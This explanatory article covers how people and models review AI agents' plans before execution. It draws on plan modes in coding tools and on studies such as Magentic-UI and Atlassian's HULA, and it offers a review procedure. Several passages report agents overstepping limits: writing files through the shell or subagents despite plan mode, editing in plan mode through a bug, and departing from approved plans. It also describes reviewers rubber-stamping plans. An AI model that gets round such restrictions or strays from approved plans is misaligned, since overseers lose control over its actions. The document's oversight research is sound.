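# Feedback on the plans of AI agents, given before or apart from their execution

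## What a plan is and where it can be judged

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions as well as writing text. It may search the web, edit files, run commands or pay for a flight. Many agents first write out what they intend to do, and a person or another model can judge that plan before any work starts. Software companies use these judgments to catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and researchers use them to train models that plan better. Both uses assume that a plan judged good leads to a good result and that the judgment still applies to what the agent does next, but either assumption can be false.

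A plan is an account of the steps an agent intends to take, written by the agent before it takes them. Someone who has seen nothing else can read it. Anthropic's lesson for software engineers, *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, includes an example that fits on half a screen. The plan is for a feature that lets customers look up the status of their claims. It lists three files to create or change and an order of work: first the server code that supplies the status, then the panel that displays it, then a link in the site's navigation. The one risk it lists is that an existing system accepts only 50 requests per second, so the panel has to store earlier answers. It ends with the tests that will show the change works.

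The planner is the model that writes the plan, or the phase of one model's work in which it does so. The executor is the model or program that turns the plan into actions. One model often does both jobs, but they can be split. In Gemini CLI, Google's terminal coding agent, *Plan Mode* can use a Pro model, which is stronger at reasoning, for planning and a faster Flash model for implementation. If the Pro model is unavailable, a faster model does the planning too, without notice to the user. The trajectory is the record of what the agent did and observed during execution.

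### Planning first, or one step at a time

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent finishes its plan before it starts acting, so someone can review the plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied such agents as daily assistants. The agent writes a plan with steps and sub-steps, then converts it into a series of calls to tools such as a flight-booking service. The best-known alternative is ReAct, short for "reasoning" and "acting". A ReAct agent reasons briefly, takes one action, reads the result and reasons again. Its context (the text the model reads before each step) may include a plan, but the design doesn't require one, and the agent can revise the plan at any step.

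He and colleagues argue that separating planning from execution makes the task clearer to users and gives them an overall picture of what the agent will do. The drawback is that the planner must settle on a plan before seeing what happens during execution. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Microsoft research prototype for agents that work alongside people, gives the simple example of a product that has sold out by the time the agent tries to buy it.

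In practice the designs overlap. Coding agents often plan first and then execute in something close to a ReAct loop. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, the company's coding agent, Codex, calls the model, performs the actions that the model's output indicates, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels it. In such a system, an approved plan is more text for the model to read, not a program that the computer runs line by line. Mozannar and colleagues considered making the plan a Python program, which can express far more than a list of steps, but chose a sequence of instructions in ordinary English because users would find a program harder to understand.

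Reviewing a plan can catch a kind of mistake that reviewing single actions tends to miss. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells that charger. If nobody had seen the plan, the agent would open Amazon, search for the charger, filter by laptop model, compare the ratings and put the best one in the basket. Each step is sensible given the one before it, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have little reason to refuse any. The mistake is the choice of shop, which the agent doesn't revisit in any later step but which a reviewer could see in the first line of the plan.

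Similarly, a programming agent that has decided a crash comes from missing input checks can add one check after another, running the tests each time, while the real fault is in the code that produces the bad input. Someone reviewing each change separately would find nothing wrong.

### Plan mode in coding agents

Companies now build the pause for review into their coding agents, usually as a feature called "plan mode". The one in Anthropic's Claude Code is typical. The user turns it on with a key press or a command. The agent then explores by reading files and running shell commands (text commands to the operating system), without editing the code, and writes a plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it but check each edit, or stay in plan mode and explain what should change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.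 Approval ends plan mode, and the agent starts to edit.

Plan modes differ mostly in how much conversation comes before the plan. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent asks clarifying questions before it researches the code. Gemini CLI waits for the user to agree informally to a strategy before it drafts the formal plan. The Plan agent that Microsoft (2026) added to its Visual Studio editor asks questions when something is ambiguous and drafts the plan right away when the task is simple.

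A more important difference is what keeps the agent from starting work early. In Claude Code in December 2025, it was mostly an instruction in the prompt. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, examined the program and found that the plan was an ordinary text file in its own folder, with no structure beyond the text. Entering plan mode added a fairly short prompt to the model's context, which contained an instruction to change nothing except the plan file and a list of suggested steps, from understanding the request to writing the final plan. Reminders followed at intervals. Ronacher had expected the program to make the tools read-only, but the editing tools were still there, and the agent seemed to use one of them to write the plan. He concluded that a user could paste a version of the same prompt into a normal session and lose little apart from the approval screen.

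Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* distinguishes instructions from permissions. Telling an agent in a prompt not to change any files guides its behavior but doesn't change its permissions. An agent restricted only by instructions can disregard them.

By late 2026 most of the main products document something firmer than a request, though the restrictions have gaps:

- Anthropic now blocks edits in Claude Code until the user approves the plan. The exception is a terminal session in which the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that removes nearly all checks. Anthropic's lesson for engineers leaves the exception out and states flatly that Claude cannot edit files before acceptance.
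- Google enforces the restriction in Gemini CLI with a policy engine. It permits a fixed list of tools, most of them for reading and searching, and lets the agent write only Markdown files in the plans folder. Shell commands are not on the list, although users can add rules that allow some of them.
- In xAI's *Plan Mode* the program rejects calls to the editing tools, but the agent can still write to files through the shell. The restriction also doesn't extend to subagents, the helper agents that the main one starts.
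- GitHub gives the plan agent in Copilot read-only tools for its research, and the agent makes no code changes before the user's approval.

Restrictions can also fail. In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a user named Carlos reported this problem in a 2026 version of the editor, and the reply on the company's forum called it a known issue.

A plan on the screen is good evidence, but not proof, that the work has not begun. A record of approval is weaker evidence that a person has read the plan. For example, when Gemini CLI runs inside an automated script, its policy engine approves the move from planning to execution, and the agent then implements the plan without asking about any of its actions. By contrast, xAI's agent requires users in interactive sessions to review the plan even if they have told it to approve everything automatically.

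What the executor receives after approval also varies. Ronacher found that Claude Code read the plan file back from disk and worked from that. Anthropic now offers an optional setting that lets users clear the preceding context when they approve a plan. The executor then loses anything the planner learned but did not write down, unless it finds it out again. This is a good reason to want detailed plans, and some companies ask for them. A version of OpenAI's *plan prompt* for Codex calls for a plan that is "decision complete", meaning that it leaves the implementer no decisions to make. Anthropic's lesson advises engineers to keep revising until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. According to OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a planning template much like the published one enabled Codex to work for more than seven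 hours from a single prompt.

But a plan also has to be read by a reviewer, who has limited time. The Claude Code prompt that Ronacher examined required a plan to be concise enough to scan quickly and detailed enough to execute. These requirements conflict, and the plan that suits the executor best may not be the one a reviewer can judge best.

### Forms of feedback

A reviewer can respond to a plan in several ways, some more informative than others. A rating gives one plan a number, while a ranking puts two or more plans in order without showing whether any of them is good enough. The ordinary plan-mode menu includes neither, but both are convenient for comparing or training planners.

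A comment points out something to change. In Google's example, the reviewer leaves a note in the plan file asking whether a step should use the existing logging code instead. xAI lets users comment on single lines and approve a plan while comments are still pending. An edit goes further, because the reviewer rewrites the step. This produces a new plan, and judgments of the old one don't automatically apply to it. Gemini CLI handles this by having the agent refine the edited plan and present it again for final approval.

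Approval, a yes or a no, is the crudest form of feedback and the one that lets the agent start. In Magentic-UI, nothing runs until the user presses the accept button or types "accept".

People can also return to the plan after a run has gone wrong. If an agent has built the wrong thing, Cursor advises users to undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often quicker than fixing the work through further prompts.

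The most common reason for wanting feedback early is to save time and effort. A run can take minutes to hours, and Mozannar and colleagues argue that clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less of both than correcting it afterwards. Agents can also take irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data, and a reviewer who sees the plan first can still stop them. Finally, rewarding understandable plans in training should produce more plans that people can check.

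All of this assumes that somebody reads the plan, which Nadeem (2026) came to doubt in *Plan mode is dead*. Nadeem had built a coding app, Nuanced, around long-lived plans that users would work out with the agent and approve before implementation. Early users showed surprisingly little interest in them. The plans were long and written by an AI, and Nadeem also had trouble paying attention to them. The team added a guided tour of the important parts, but this put even more text on the screen. Nadeem also came to think that settling the plan before implementation was the wrong order, because people usually understand part of a problem, try something, and change their minds about the rest. Nadeem argues that better models have nearly removed one purpose of plan modes, which is to give the agent precise enough instructions. Nadeem thinks the other purpose, helping people understand what they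 are building, matters more than before, but that a plan mode is the wrong tool for it.

This is the maker's account of one product's failure, and Nuanced's documents may have been unusually heavy. Some evidence suggests that people do engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3% of requests to permit a single action. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because most single actions are routine and many of the plan rejections are probably requests for revision, which users make by choosing "No, keep planning". Still, the high rejection rate shows that at least some users do not approve plans automatically.

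### Two plans for one bug

The following example and its numbers are invented. A calendar program shows some appointments a day early to users in certain time zones. A planner writes two plans to fix the error.

Plan A has four steps: write a test that reproduces the wrong date, trace where the date changes, correct the code at that point, and run all the tests.

Plan B is two pages long. It names eleven files, proposes a new function for formatting dates, describes how each screen will use it, and includes a section on risks. It also assumes the fault is in the code that displays dates.

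A coding agent carries out two plans many times each, from the same starting point. Plan A succeeds in 60% of runs and plan B in 40%. Reviewers who see only the plans prefer B because it is more detailed.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | the task | the calendar bug |
| $p$ | a plan for the task | plan A or plan B |
| $E$ | the executor | the coding agent |
| $r$ | the outcome of one run | 1 if the tests pass, 0 if they fail |
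| $J(p)$ | the plan score, a judgment made without seeing the plan executed | higher for B |
| $V_E(p)$ | the plan value, the average outcome when $E$ carries out $p$ | 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B |

In symbols, the plan value is

$$V_E(p) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, p, E\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs. It has to be an average because the same agent with the same plan does not do the same thing twice. If someone ran each plan only once (one complete execution is a rollout), B would succeed while A failed 16% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and 48% of the time the two plans would tie.

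A plan's value, $V_E$, depends on the executor $E$. A strong coding agent may do well with four lines, while a weaker one might need the detail in plan B, so the order of the two plans could reverse. A program like Gemini CLI, which can change models between planning and implementation, can therefore change a plan's value without changing its text.

A judgment of the plan can fail to deliver a good result at three separate links.

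The reviewers gave plan B the higher score $J$, but plan A has the higher value $V_E$. Even careful reviewers can make this mistake, because B's detail is obvious on the page and its false assumption about where the fault lies is hard to spot without tracing the bug. He et al. suspect something similar happened in their study, where plausible plans may have led people to trust an agent that was wrong.

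**From plan to behavior.** The executor may skip steps, reorder them or do something else altogether, and agents do depart from plans that people have approved. The plan can also change after approval. In its lesson, Anthropic tells engineers to update the plan file whenever the implementation departs from it. This keeps the file accurate, but the reviewer approved an earlier version, and that approval doesn't cover the changes unless someone reviews them.

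**From behavior to outcome.** An executor can follow plan A exactly and still fail, because the trace leads into code it cannot change or because the test it wrote doesn't reproduce the bug. The measurement can also be wrong, since the tests may pass while the date is still incorrect in a time zone they don't cover.

The last two links are both inside the plan value. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, and assume that the plan affects the outcome only through what the agent does. Then

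$$V_E(p) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x, p, E)\;\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, \tau\,]$$

The first factor is the chance that this executor, given this plan, behaves in a certain way, and the second is how well that behavior turns out. Different combinations of the two can produce the same measured value of 0.6. The agent might follow plan A in every run and succeed in 60% of them. Or it might follow the plan in 75% of its runs and succeed in 70% of those, then depart from it in the rest and succeed in 30% of those, for an overall rate of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. In the first case, a stricter executor wouldn't raise the success rate. In the second, it might raise the rate to as much as 70%, provided the runs in which the agent departed from the plan weren't harder to begin with.

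Departing from plan B could even help. If an agent sets out to rewrite the display code, notices that the dates are already wrong before they reach that code, and drops the plan to fix the real fault, its run will be among the 40% that count as successes for B.

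## Asking people to review, edit and approve plans

What an agent has to write in its plan matters as much as who reviews it. In the calendar example, a reviewer could reject plan B for the right reason only if the agent had written down its guess about where the fault lies. A reviewer can check the claim "the error is in the code that displays dates" in a few minutes, but the same guess is easy to miss behind a list of eleven files to change.

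### What a plan should contain

Some open-source projects keep their agents' plans alongside the code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined such plans and found that they most often contained implementation steps, the files and locations to change, and ways to test the result. It treats these as a minimum and suggests that a plan lacking any of them is probably too vague to guide an agent. Few projects publish their plans, so the sample may be unusual. The minimum is also easy to meet. Plan B would need only one added line about tests, because the minimum doesn't include stating assumptions.

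The reasons people interrupt agents are a better guide. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. A plan can expose these problems early if the agent restates the request, gives its reason for the approach and lists what it will leave alone. The plan should also list any tool whose effects the user cannot undo, such as one that makes payments or sends email.

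The right level of detail for a plan is harder to settle. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Excel at Microsoft, which they describe in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*. They told the agent to write at most seven steps of one sentence each and to leave out low-level implementation, so that ordinary users could read and edit the plan. An engineer changing a payment system would want more detail.

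The number of steps is a poor measure of how hard a plan is to review. Magentic-UI's plans had a median length of two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, yet five of the twelve people who tried the system found its plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. Such a step is hard to judge because the reviewer may accept one idea but not another. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes a sample comment asking the agent to split an overly broad step so that it extracts material from its sources before interpreting it. The handbook also advises against approving a plan because it is long or confident.

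A reasonable rule is to ask for detail where the reviewer may know something the agent doesn't, or where a wrong choice would be hard to undo, and to leave the rest to the executor.

### Who reviews, and what they can change

The reviewer is usually the person who asked for the work, who knows what the result is for but may not know whether the plan would produce it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) studies a woman with no formal training in software who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She approved or revised each proposed approach before the agent implemented it. She could judge pages and workflows by trying them in a private test version, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable. Several of the system's backup monitors turned out to check only that intermediate events had occurred. A plan to "monitor the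 backups" would probably have looked fine to her and to many engineers.

For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing one another's replies. Programmers do similar things with plans. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) asked two models for plans, had the one that did better merge them, and had the other check the result. Another, quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), sends tricky specifications to a stronger model for review and says that this greatly improves the plan "surprisingly often". A second model is cheap, but it may miss the same problems as the first. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge this possibility because their coding and reviewing agents came from one model family.

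People can also write the plan themselves and ask the agent to find flaws in it. This takes more effort at the start but saves some effort later. One programmer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds code changes much less taxing to review when the agent has followed exact instructions.

In some systems, the reviewer can only approve a plan or send it back. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) works this way, and a request for revision can start the planner again with the user's feedback. Reviewers can't break such a plan by accident, but someone who wants to correct a web address in it has to explain the change and wait for a new plan instead of typing in the right address.

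A ranking is useful if the agent can offer two real alternatives, because the reviewer has to work out where they differ. Ratings help people choose among more plans than they can carry out, as when experts rate research proposals, but a rating of a single plan doesn't show the agent what to correct. Direct editing gives the reviewer the most control, but it also lets them make a good plan worse, as many people did in He and colleagues' experiment.

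### Six everyday tasks

He and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analyzed the results of 248 of them. Each person did six tasks with an agent. One group of 63 let the agent plan and act automatically. A group of 64 took the plan as given but checked each action, and could let it proceed, send the agent feedback or specify a different action. A group of 61 could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the agent then carried it out automatically. The last group, of 60, both edited plans and checked actions.

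The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it had a flaw. They scored every plan, including the edited ones, on a five-point scale:

1. The plan does not cover the requirements of the task.
2. It covers them but breaks a format rule.
3. It covers them, but at least one step points to the wrong action.
4. It covers them, but details that an action needs are missing or wrong.
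5. It covers all the requirements and has all the necessary details.

The important format rule was that each top-level step should call for one action. The executor turned each of these steps into a single action, so if a step needed two, one would be lost. A tutorial explained this to the participants.

The table gives the average scores and the share of runs that ended correctly. Where it lists two scores after editing, the first is for the group whose agent then acted automatically, and the second is for the group that also checked its agent's actions.

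| Task | Original plan | Score before editing | Score after editing | Success, fully automatic | Success, actions checked | Success, plan edited | Success, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card payment | No step to look up the card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
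| 3. TV repair | A last step that fits no tool | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing improved the score on task 1 and lowered it on tasks 3 to 6. Averaged over all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

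The currency task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in its second step, so the executor bought the euros and stopped. The remedy was to split that step in two. People who could only check actions never succeeded, because they could correct an action but could not add the missing sale, which had no step of its own. Most people who could edit the plan also missed the fault, and probably only about one in eight fixed it. If 12% of them had raised the score from 2 to 5 and the rest had left the plan alone, the average would have been 2.36, which is close to the measured scores and fits the success rates of 10% and 13%.

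In the TV repair task, the plan ended with a step to notify the user of the booking, but the agent had no tool for this. In the sample run the researchers describe, the agent instead submitted the repair request a second time. Participants should have deleted the step, but their edits lowered the average score.

The credit card plan was flawed because it had no step to look up the full card number from its last five digits. He and colleagues write that this stops the agent from carrying out the whole task correctly, but that is hard to reconcile with the 78% success rate in fully automatic runs.

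The alarm plan was correct before anyone edited it. It set a 7:30 alarm for weekdays, canceled Thursday's and set a new one for Thursday evening. With editing, success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent acted automatically and from 89% to 82% when people checked its actions. The controls made it easy to damage a correct plan. Participants used the delete button most, 394 times across all the tasks, while they added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything nested under it, and participants asked for an undo button. Someone could also have merged two steps that looked like one job without noticing that this would drop an action.

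The two editing groups had the same controls, so the gap between their scores on the alarm plan (4.3 and 4.8) may be chance. It may also reflect learning, because the tasks came in random order and people who had checked actions on earlier tasks had seen how a step becomes an action.

The trip to Japan failed during execution. The plan was to show the user several itineraries, ask which one to take, and then book hotels. In automatic runs, the executor usually picked a route that did not match the request and booked hotels for it. Users could prevent this by checking the actions, but not by editing the plan. This was the only task on which checking led to a statistically clear improvement in the outcome. Even so, more than three quarters of the people who checked ended up with the wrong trip. To spot the mistake, they had to compare the itinerary with a request that contained eleven items,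 including a visit to the deer park in Nara on a particular day.

#### Trust in good and bad plans

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated if a person said yes to a plan that scored 5 or no to a plan that scored lower. Across tasks and groups, trust was calibrated in only 3% to 27% of cases on the three tasks with flawed plans, and in 75% to 97% on the other three.

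The difference arose because people trusted nearly every plan, not because they judged the correct ones more accurately. In the fully automatic group, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the correct ones 87%. Half the plans were flawed, so trusting every plan would have produced calibrated trust in half the cases, and the actual average was also about half.

Being able to edit the plans did not help. On the alarm task it made people's trust less well calibrated, and those who edited the plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. He and colleagues suggest the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the requirements. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

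This measure of trust has a weakness. The question was about the outcome, but the measure compares people's answers with the plan score. The credit card plan scored 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, although 79% of the fully automatic group trusted it and 78% of their runs succeeded. The trip plan scored 5, so the 81% who trusted it counted as calibrated, but only 6% of their runs succeeded.

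Over the whole experiment, plans that the researchers scored higher succeeded more often. Plans that scored 1 or 2 succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for those that scored 3 or 4 and 66.7% for those that scored 5. The rank correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.40 between the plan score and success, and 0.06 between the plan score and participants' trust in the plan. But the experiment had only six tasks, so these figures depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

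Of 717 runs whose plan got the top score of 5, 235 still failed. In about half of these failures, the executor chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as the route. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step.

These numbers may not apply to professional work. The participants were crowd workers handling invented accounts in a simulated environment, where a mistake cost them at most a £0.05 bonus. They had no special knowledge of the tasks, whereas engineers often know the code that a plan would change. The three flawed plans were all for tasks that pilot participants considered risky, and the three correct plans were all for tasks they considered safe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of the risk. The researchers also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which may make editing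 look slightly less harmful than it was.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by the time the paper came out in 2025. Current agents would make fewer of these execution errors, and most don't turn each step of a plan into exactly one action. The finding about trust is more likely to hold for newer models, because they write more convincing plans. It is still unknown whether expert reviewers would also trust good and bad plans equally.

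### Co-planning in Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues call their approach to joint planning "co-planning". If a request is unclear, the agent that directs the others first asks a question. It then writes a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message. The directing agent uses the edits and comments to update the plan, and the user reviews it again, until the user accepts it. Reviewing each updated plan gives users a chance to notice that an edit has broken something, or that the directing agent has misunderstood it.

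After a successful run, the system can also write a plan based on what the agents did and save it for similar tasks. Such a plan has worked at least once, but a website may change before the plan is reused.

The researchers tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may require web browsing, reading files and running code. Working alone, the agents completed 30.3% of the tasks. They completed 51.9% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. When the simulated user was a stronger model without the extra information, they completed 42.6%.

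The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% shows that a well-informed helper is useful, but not how much of the benefit came from reviewing the plan, because the simulated user also helped in two other ways. The agents could ask it for help when they were stuck, which they did in 10% of tasks. If they produced no final answer, the simulated user supplied one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained, if all of them were correct. The human-written plans often contained the answer, and the simulated user sometimes gave it away despite careful instructions. The researchers estimated that this happened in 6% of the tasks in which the agents answered for themselves.

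Twelve people also used Magentic-UI for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They often edited plans before execution, usually to add personal preferences, which the agent could not have known. Several thought the agent followed the plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not adopt their changes.

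A new user may also have no basis for judging a plan. One participant was "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they were using the interface for the first time and did not know exactly how it worked. Another noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website, which defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

### What approval meant at Atlassian

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit et al., 2024) is one of the few published records of what happens to approved plans in real work. It describes HULA, a system that Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, gave its own engineers in 2024. An engineer picks a Jira issue, a written description of a bug or feature. A planning agent lists the files that seem relevant and describes how each should change. The engineer can edit the list or the plan, or add instructions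 and have the agent write a new plan. Once the engineer approves the plan, a coding agent makes the changes. If the engineer is satisfied with the code, it becomes a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the product.

Engineers used HULA on 663 issues over two months:

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage | Share of approved plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
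| Jira issues | 663 | | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 100% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% | 22% |
| Colleagues merged it | 56 | 59% | 13% |

Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports an approval rate of 82% and a merge rate of 59%, but the two rates have different denominators. About one in eight approved plans led to merged code. The largest drop-off came after the engineers had seen the code and before any colleague had reviewed it.

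Seven out of eight approved plans were not necessarily bad. The code may have been poor even where the plan was sound, and engineers could also move the generated code to a separate branch and change it themselves. Approving a plan in HULA also carried almost no risk, because it led only to a draft that the engineer could throw away. A sensible engineer might therefore approve a doubtful plan just to see the result. If approval let the system spend money or delete data, it would be much stronger evidence that the engineer trusted the plan.

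Other results suggest that the engineers had reservations about the plans. In a survey of users, 41% agreed that HULA's plans accurately matched the issue description. This is a share of people and the 82% is a share of plans, so the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest that engineers approved many plans without thinking them accurate. In a separate test on 369 completed issues, without human help, the planner found on average only 30% of the files that engineers had changed, compared with 86% on a public benchmark of open-source bugs. Atlassian's issues gave the planner much less information. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues observe that they tended to be shorter, with a median of 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 295 in the benchmark.

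The 82% also combines plans that engineers approved as written with those they had first edited or regenerated. The figures don't show whether the approved plans were better than the 94 that engineers did not approve, because those 94 were never run. Atlassian would have had to run some of them to find out.

### How developers review plans now

Reviewing plans has become a normal part of using coding agents. Ferris and Bonilla cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues suggesting that experienced developers control agents by writing prompts, approving plans and checking the results. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds reviewing the plan especially important when the request was fairly vague.

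Not everyone who uses agents reviews their plans first. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used agents for many kinds of work, but on production software they usually delegated only small tasks, which one developer described as lasting a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Reading a plan for a task that small may take longer than running the task and checking the result.

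People who carefully review one kind of output don't always review another as carefully. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who reported checking most or all of their agents' code with care, 61% also often let some kind of action, such as running a command, go ahead without looking at it closely. The survey did not measure the review of plans, but engineers who review code thoroughly may not read plans as closely, especially if they expect to catch any problem in the code.

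There seems to be no published count of how often professional developers approve a plan unchanged. The closest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested their spreadsheet plan mode in February 2026 with 24 people who knew how to use formulas. Each person did one task with plan mode and a similar one without it, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule. Only 10 of the 24 made any change to the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly on the screen. Yet 14 spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps, so some people seem to like having control over a plan even when they don't use it.

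These users told the agent most of what they wanted before there was a plan to read. With plan mode, they stated about nine requirements each on average, including about four in answer to the agent's clarifying questions and fewer than one after seeing the plan. Users of plan mode spent fewer turns correcting the spreadsheet afterwards (1.4 against 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 minutes against 8.8), and the finished spreadsheets had similar contents with and without plan mode. For someone with only a few minutes, answering good questions may be more useful than studying the plan.

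That conclusion may not hold for programming. The spreadsheet tasks were short and mostly a matter of taste, so there was little room for a serious factual mistake like the one in plan B. Programmers also seem more demanding, judging by how often Claude Code users reject plans, although Anthropic's figure does not show how many accepted plans users had edited first.

### A procedure for reviewing a plan

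Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem found in these studies. It suits work that would take the agent at least several minutes or could do lasting damage. For smaller jobs, it is quicker to let the agent finish and then check the result.

1. Have the agent ask its questions first. Before opening the plan, write down in two or three lines what you expect to change, what must stay the same, and how you will know that the work succeeded. It is harder to form an independent view after reading a well-organized plan.
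2. Check that the plan restates the request, gives a reason for the approach, lists the files and tools involved, and includes a test of the result. If something is missing, send the plan back before judging the rest.
3. Find the assumption that would waste the most work if it were false, and check it against something other than the plan. For plan B, this means asking for a test that shows where the date first goes wrong.
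4. Work out what action each step will lead to. Look for steps that need two actions, steps that need a tool the agent doesn't have, and information that a later step needs but no earlier step obtains.
5. Correct facts and preferences directly. If the order or structure is wrong, describe the problem and let the planner rewrite the plan, since it is easy to break something by moving steps around. In either case, read the whole plan again before approving it.
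6. Mark any choice that the plan leaves open, such as which itinerary to book, and tell the agent to stop there and ask. When it does, compare the options with the original request.
7. Choose how much freedom the approval gives. One option in Claude Code's approval menu is auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that this is neither a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage) nor a guarantee.
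8. Keep the approved version, and later record whether anyone used the result.

A reviewer who has time for only one of these should probably choose the third, because a false assumption can spoil every later step.

### Signs that reviewers are approving plausible text

Reviewers may be responding to how a plan reads rather than what it proposes if their comments are about its clarity or organization and never mention a particular file, step or fact. The same may be true if they can't name the plan's main assumption a minute after approving it, take no longer to approve a two-page plan than a four-line one, or notice a problem and approve the plan anyway, like the Magentic-UI user with the aquarium prices. For a team, a high approval rate combined with little use of the results, as at Atlassian, is a warning sign.

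Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A high approval rate, for example, could mean that the planner is very good. A team can test its reviewers more directly by mixing a few plans with known faults into the ordinary ones. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did something similar with her software tests. She did not trust a test just because it passed, so she had failures recreated to confirm that the tests caught them.

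The team then needs two numbers, the share $s$ of sound plans that reviewers approve and the share $f$ of faulty plans that they approve. If a fraction $q$ of all plans are sound, the chance that an approved plan is sound is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{q\,s}{q\,s + (1-q)\,f}$$

Suppose half of all plans are sound. If reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the faulty ones, 75% of the approved plans will be sound. If people in He and colleagues' fully automatic group had approved the plans they trusted and rejected the rest, they would have approved 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the faulty ones, and about 50.3% of the approved plans would have been sound.

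The planted faults should resemble real ones, such as a wrong cause for a bug or a missing lookup, because spelling mistakes and missing headings would test only proofreading. Someone also has to make sure that the agent never carries out a plan with a planted fault, even if a reviewer approves it.

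## Grading plans with rubrics, model critics and verifiers

Teams can test a model that grades plans the same way they would test a human reviewer, by measuring how many sound plans and how many faulty ones it approves. The model's advantage is speed, which matters because training a planner can take tens of thousands of judgments, far more than a group of experts could supply.

A model can rate a plan on a general quality scale, check it against a rubric (a list of requirements written for one task), rank it against another plan, or write a critique for the planner to act on. If the rules of the task are explicit enough, an ordinary program can check the plan instead. These methods catch different mistakes, and most could easily miss the false assumption in plan B.

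### A general quality scale

The simplest approach is to grade every plan by the same criteria. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this as part of its Goal-Plan-Action framework, which divides the evaluation of an agent among several model graders. One scores whether the agent reached its goal, another the quality of its plan, and another whether it followed the plan. Others score its tool use, logic and efficiency.

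The Plan Quality grader scores a plan from 0 to 3. A plan gets a 3 if it addresses the request in clear, necessary and feasible steps with enough detail, and a 0 if it doesn't address the request or couldn't achieve it. The criteria for 1 and 2 are deliberately loose. The grader also checks whether the plan's tools exist, whether the plan uses them as their descriptions allow, and whether it avoids looking up information the agent already has.

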